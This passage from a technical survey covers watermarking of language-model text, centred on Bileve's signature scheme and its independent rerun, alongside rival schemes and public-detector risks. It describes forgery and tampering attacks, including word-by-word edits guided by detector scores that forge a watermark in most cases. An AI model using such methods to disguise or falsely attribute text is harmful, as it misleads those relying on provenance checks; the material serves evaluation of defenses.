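On Unigram, the attack reduced the z-score of one example from 10.9 to 10.5, against a detection threshold of 6. In a 300-token text, that drop means three or four fewer green tokens, and the attacker could have turned nearly 40 more red before the score fell below the threshold. On SLS, inserting one word broke the signature and left no sign of where the text came from. On Bileve, the signature failed but the coarse test gave a p-value of 0.01, so the detector classified the text as model output that somebody had altered. After rounding, this is the lowest p-value the test can produce, so it does not show how much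 of the signal remained.

The attack changed words without regard to their signature bits, so it was expected to break the signature. A forger who knew the scheme would use the signature preservation attack instead.

Zhou and colleagues tested that attack separately, again with one example. They altered the third of five segments and calculated a p-value for each segment. The third segment's was clearly higher than the other four, in line with the rise in its alignment cost from −2.5 to −1.3. They set no limit for how much a segment must differ from the rest before the detector reports tampering. They seem to have replaced most of the segment's tokens, which is the easiest case for the local test.

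The paper demonstrates each of the two attacks on Bileve only once, so the results show that the detector can respond as intended, but not how often it does. Pang and colleagues, by contrast, used a whole test set to measure how many of their altered texts still passed as watermarked.

Zhou and colleagues did not test learned forgeries, because they consider the signature unlearnable. That argument does not cover the coarse signal, which uses the same key sequence for every response.

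Zhou and colleagues could have tested whether a forger can learn Bileve's coarse signal. They describe the training method step by step in an appendix, and Gu and colleagues had already included Kuditipudi and colleagues' stored-sequence watermark in their study of learnability. A forger who learned the signal could cause the same false verdict 4 as somebody who holds Ξ. The random starting point should make the signal harder to learn, because it changes which tokens the program favours at each position from one response to the next, but an experiment would be needed to measure how much protection this gives.

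## Independent tests and later research

In August 2026, Xiaoyan Feng and four co-authors, mostly at Griffith University, published results from running Bileve's code on a newer model. Their paper, *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, mainly presents a competing watermark called Cocktail. Nobody else appears to have rerun Bileve, and Zhou and colleagues do not appear to have replied to these results.

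Feng and colleagues kept the code's default settings and used Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about one billion parameters. They generated 500 watermarked texts from the openings of news articles and compared them with 500 unwatermarked texts. Each Bileve text had 44 message tokens and 512 signature tokens.

### Intact texts that fail the signature check

The signature was valid on only 8.9% of the untouched texts. When the researchers instead checked the tokens the program had stored during generation, every signature was valid. The failures came from re-tokenization, the process of splitting the delivered text into tokens again.

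Most words can be built from tokens in more than one way, which can make the signature fail even on unedited text. Suppose the next signature bit is 1 and the model's first choice is the token "water", which hashes to 0. The program might instead pick "wa", which hashes to 1, and then "ter", which carries the following bit. The text still reads "water", so a detector that splits it again will probably find the single token "water" and read a 0. It will also have one token too few, which shifts every later bit by one place.

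Bileve probably produces more of these unusual splits than ordinary generation does, because it rejects the top candidate about half the time and the next candidate may be a fragment of the same word. Few such splits are needed to explain the failures. If each token had the same independent chance of splitting differently, a chance of one in 230 would explain a 91.1% failure rate over 556 tokens. At that rate, about 73% of 300-token texts, the length in Zhou and colleagues' paper, would also fail. The longer signature therefore accounts for only part of the problem.

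An intact text with a failed signature would normally receive verdict 4, that somebody altered it. But with the code's default of 20 random sequences, no text can meet the paper's threshold, so the same text would receive verdict 5, that it came from another source.

In the rerun, all of the altered texts failed the signature check, but so did 91.1% of the intact ones. An invalid signature is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely after tampering as without it, which makes it almost worthless as evidence of tampering. The error also favours the provider, because if a model wrote something harmful and a user published it unchanged, the detector would wrongly report it as altered about nine times out of ten. A valid signature is still useful evidence, because no unwatermarked text passed.

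The fault looks repairable. A provider could split each finished text into tokens again before sending it and regenerate those that fail, but at a pass rate of 8.9% this would take about eleven attempts per answer. The provider could use less computation by ruling out problematic tokens during generation, or by writing the bits into characters, as the signature scheme behind Bileve does. Nobody has tested these changes on Bileve.

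### Text quality and running time

Bileve's texts had a perplexity of 62.2, compared with 10.3 for Cocktail's under the same measurement. This sixfold difference is hard to reconcile with Zhou and colleagues' report that human readers noticed no loss of quality.

The model's larger vocabulary may explain part of the gap. The random term in Bileve's ranking score grows with vocabulary size, which is about 128,000 tokens for Llama-3.2-1B. With the paper's γ of 0.001, the term could move a candidate by up to 128 places in the ranking, compared with about 50 for OPT-1.3B. A provider would have to adjust γ for each model, and a smaller value might have given better text in the rerun.

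Scoring one text took 144 seconds on a high-end laptop, even after Feng and colleagues had sped up the code. Each pass of the test compares 433 overlapping stretches of the text with the key sequence at 80 positions, about 35,000 alignments in total. The default test needs 21 passes, one for the real sequence and 20 for random ones. A p-value of 0.01 would require at least 100 passes, which would take more than 11 minutes at the same speed. The detector could skip this test if a text had a valid signature, but few texts did.

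These results come from one small model, one set of prompts and researchers who propose a rival scheme. The settings also differ from the paper's. The re-tokenization result is still convincing, because the same signatures all passed when the test used the stored tokens. Feng and colleagues give no detection rate for Bileve's coarse signal, so the only direct evidence on that part of the design still comes from Zhou and colleagues.

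The 512 signature tokens may be closer to what a real deployment needs than the paper's 256. The code uses ECDSA, a standard signature algorithm. In *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) put the minimum length of an ECDSA signature at 512 bits for the usual level of security. The minimum is 384 bits for the most widely used version of BLS signatures, which are more compact. With one bit per token and a 44-token message, a Bileve text would then need about 430 to 560 tokens, rather than 300, unless the provider accepted weaker security.

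### Tamper evidence without a signature

Cocktail also puts two signals into the same text, but both are statistical. Each uses green lists and its own secret key. The robust signal's list at each position depends on one preceding token, so an edit disturbs only a couple of positions. The fragile signal's list depends on the whole text so far, so changing a word alters every later list.

The program applies the lists one after another, in 30 rounds per token, by a method from Google's SynthID watermark. In each round it changes a token's probability p(x) to

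p′(x) = (1 + g(x) − q) · p(x),

where g(x) is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and q is the total probability of the green tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If only the first is green, its probability rises to 0.84. If only the second is green, the first token's probability falls to 0.36. If both have the same colour, nothing changes. The average over the four cases is 0.6, as it was before, so the watermark does not favour any token in the long run.

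The detector calculates one z-score for a robust signal and another for a fragile signal. If both scores are high, the text is intact. If only the robust score is high, somebody has tampered with the text. If the robust score is low, the detector finds no watermark. In one example, nine word substitutions turned a cheerful passage about tiki bars into a gloomy one. The robust score fell only from 11.29 to 10.63, but the fragile score fell from 9.63 to −0.78.

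To avoid Bileve's problem with re-tokenization, Cocktail computes its lists from the text as a reader sees it. It first removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets, and ignores differences in case and spacing. Replacing 81 letters in the tiki passage with look-alikes did not change either score.

Feng and colleagues tested Cocktail on two models and two sets of prompts. With the threshold set to falsely flag 1% of intact texts, it flagged between 89.5% and 100% of altered texts, while the best of four single-signal watermarks flagged 23.1%. Cocktail needed a long fragile context to achieve this. It flagged only 7% of altered texts with a context of 40 characters, and 88% with 200 characters.

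The attacks either replaced 5% or 10% of the tokens at random or reversed the text's sentiment, with the share of words they could change capped at 5% to 30%. A single changed name or number could be harder to catch, especially near the end, where few later lists depend on it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness when only the final tokens are edited, and suggest scoring the last part of the text separately.

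Unlike Bileve's signature, Cocktail's watermark cannot be checked publicly, because its detector needs both secret keys. Anyone who holds these keys can also forge text, as in the earlier shared-key schemes.

In *DualGuard*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish a model's own harmful output from harmful text that somebody else added. They trained a network to produce two watermark signals that agree on harmless text and diverge on malicious text. The program writes the standard signal by default and switches to the other when the answer turns malicious. A malicious-looking passage that carries the second signal probably came from the model, while one that lacks it is probably a harmless answer that somebody altered. Bileve uses a signature to make the same distinction between verdicts 3 and 4.

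Li and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one, where 0.5 is chance. DualGuard averaged 0.93 for detecting spoofed text and 0.87 for tracing its source, but some results were weak at strict thresholds. On news-style text from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it found only 25.5% of spoofed texts at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It also depends on what the network classifies as malicious, so it might miss a changed date or dosage. Li and colleagues call it the first watermark that reliably detects and traces spoofing, but they did not compare it with Bileve.

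### Can a watermark be both robust and unforgeable?

Zhou and colleagues describe Bileve as the first watermarking scheme that is both robust and unforgeable. Two months after the NeurIPS conference, Fairoze and colleagues wrote that no existing scheme combined robustness, unforgeability and public detection. Their paper concerns images, so they were not judging Bileve in particular, but their definition shows why the two claims conflict. They require the same watermark to survive ordinary changes and to be infeasible to forge for an attacker who knows everything except the secret key.

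Bileve does not meet this definition because editing a text leaves only the coarse signal, which anyone with the key sequence can forge. In his dissertation, *Security, Privacy, and Provenance for Generative AI*, Fairoze (2026) claims the first publicly detectable and unforgeable watermark for language models, but this claim does not cover robustness.

Fairoze and colleagues proved that an image watermark can have all three properties if suitable components exist. Their scheme computes an embedding, a list of numbers that describes what the image looks like, and signs it. It then hides the embedding and the signature in the image with an ordinary robust watermark. A detector checks the signature and compares the signed embedding with a new one computed from the image. The two should be similar if the image has only been resized or compressed.

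The obstacle is that an attacker can manipulate embeddings. One leading model for recognising copied images had an AUC of 0.986 on ordinary image pairs. When the researchers changed each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 255, the AUC fell to 0.057, which means the model almost always ranked different images as more alike than copies. A forger could use this weakness to attach a signed embedding to another picture. Fairoze and colleagues concluded that the scheme would remain impractical without a major advance in deep learning.

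For text, *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, by Huijia Lin, Kameron Shahabi and Min Jae Song, does not use learned embeddings. It combines robustness with its edit-tolerant definition of unforgeability by requiring that a text pass the check if, and essentially only if, it is close to something the model wrote.

Their construction uses a property-preserving hash, which, unlike an ordinary hash, can be compared with another to tell whether the two original texts are similar. To sign a block of text, the program computes this hash, signs it with a standard digital signature and stores the hash with the signature. A detector first checks the signature on the stored hash, then compares that hash with one computed from the text in question. The watermark divides an answer into blocks and hides the signed hash of each block in the next one. This protects every block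 except the last, whereas Bileve's signature covers only the first 44 tokens.

Replacing one word can reverse a text's meaning, but the text would still pass because it remains close to the original. Lin and colleagues recognise that no single measure of closeness is likely to settle every question of attribution, so they add recovery, in which the detector reconstructs the model's original wording from the hidden hash and the edited text. Unlike Bileve's verdict 4, this could show a court which words somebody had changed.

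The published construction handles only substitutions. An inserted or deleted word shifts everything after it, so the later blocks no longer line up. The version that anyone can check tolerates a smaller share of errors than the secret-key version, and both need high-entropy text. The paper contains no experiments, so it is unclear how long a text would have to be or how natural it would sound.

### What a public detector gives away

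Bileve lets outsiders test for the coarse signal by giving them the key sequence. In October 2026, Milis and colleagues, at Meta and the University of Maryland, measured the risk of this kind of openness by trying to forge several watermarks with different levels of access to the detector. They used human-written answers averaging about 220 tokens.

An attacker who can see a detector's score for each token can find the lowest-scoring word, ask a language model for plausible replacements and choose the one that scores highest. Repeating this on 10% of the words forged a version of Aaronson's watermark in 56.3% of cases. Similar editing succeeded in 0.2% of cases without a detector and in 0.3% with a detector that answered only yes or no. A detector that gives a p-value is almost as risky as one that shows token scores, because the attacker can see how each replacement changes the result.

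For a Kirchenbauer-type watermark, the same word edits succeeded in only 1.3% of cases, even with full access. But the success rate was 78.6% when the attacker had a language model rephrase the whole text and steered the model towards high-scoring tokens.

Milis and colleagues did not test Bileve, but its coarse signal uses the same kind of score as Aaronson's watermark, and anyone with the key sequence can calculate that score for every token. Bileve might be easier to forge because its random numbers depend only on position, so replacing one token leaves the other scores unchanged. In the version of Aaronson's watermark they tested, each random number depends on the three preceding tokens, so an edit also changes the next three scores. Bileve's threshold of one false alarm in a hundred is also looser than the one in a thousand used in the experiment. Somebody with the key sequence could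 probably change one word in ten of a human-written article and obtain a false verdict 4.

The study also gives some idea of how well Bileve might withstand paraphrasing, which Zhou and colleagues did not test. Rephrasing by a language model, without access to a detector, removed this version of Aaronson's watermark in 70.4% of cases. Bileve might do better because a surviving token still counts when its neighbours have changed, as long as the order stays roughly the same.

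Milis and colleagues propose a compromise that uses two keys. The provider publishes one key and keeps the other secret, and the program picks one at random for each token. Anyone can test a text with the public key, while the provider can test with both. In genuine text the two scores should be about equal. A forger who works from the public detector raises only the public score, so the provider can detect the forgery from the imbalance. Without this check, the strongest forgery attack succeeded on almost all texts, but the check caught most of these forgeries.

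The method has no cryptographic guarantee, and only the provider can check for the imbalance. When both keys work the same way, the method also does little against someone who changes a few words without consulting the detector, because such edits weaken both scores about equally. Milis and colleagues note that giving one key a longer context would make the imbalance more sensitive to edits, and they credit Feng and colleagues with developing such a design at the same time.

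### What providers use

Milis and colleagues report that most providers keep their detectors secret, and that most text watermarks in commercial use preserve the model's probabilities on average. Bileve's watermark does not preserve them. They also report that no cryptographic scheme is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once. No provider appears to embed digital signatures in its models' text.

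In *VOW*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe Google's SynthID, which has marked more than ten billion pieces of content across different media. Users must upload content to a portal run by Google to check it. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text and make it detectable, but does not require them to use a signature. California requires large providers to offer a free public detection tool for images, video and audio, but not for text. Luan and colleagues also point out that signature schemes often need hundreds of tokens, which rules them out for short summaries and code completions.

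Their own system addresses the lack of trust without releasing the key. It uses a green-list watermark in which a secret function determines the colour of each token from the token and its context. To check a text, a user sends each token and its context to the provider in disguised form. The provider returns the function's values, also disguised, with a proof that it used the key it had committed to. The user then removes the disguise and counts the green tokens. The provider never sees the text and cannot falsify the result, although it can refuse to answer.

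VOW detected 99.4% of watermarked texts with 200 tokens and raised six false alarms in a million unwatermarked texts. Outsiders could use it instead of the shared key sequence to check a statistical watermark, but it does not reveal tampering. Luan and colleagues also showed that, under certain conditions, an attacker could use the detector's answers to assemble a text that passes.
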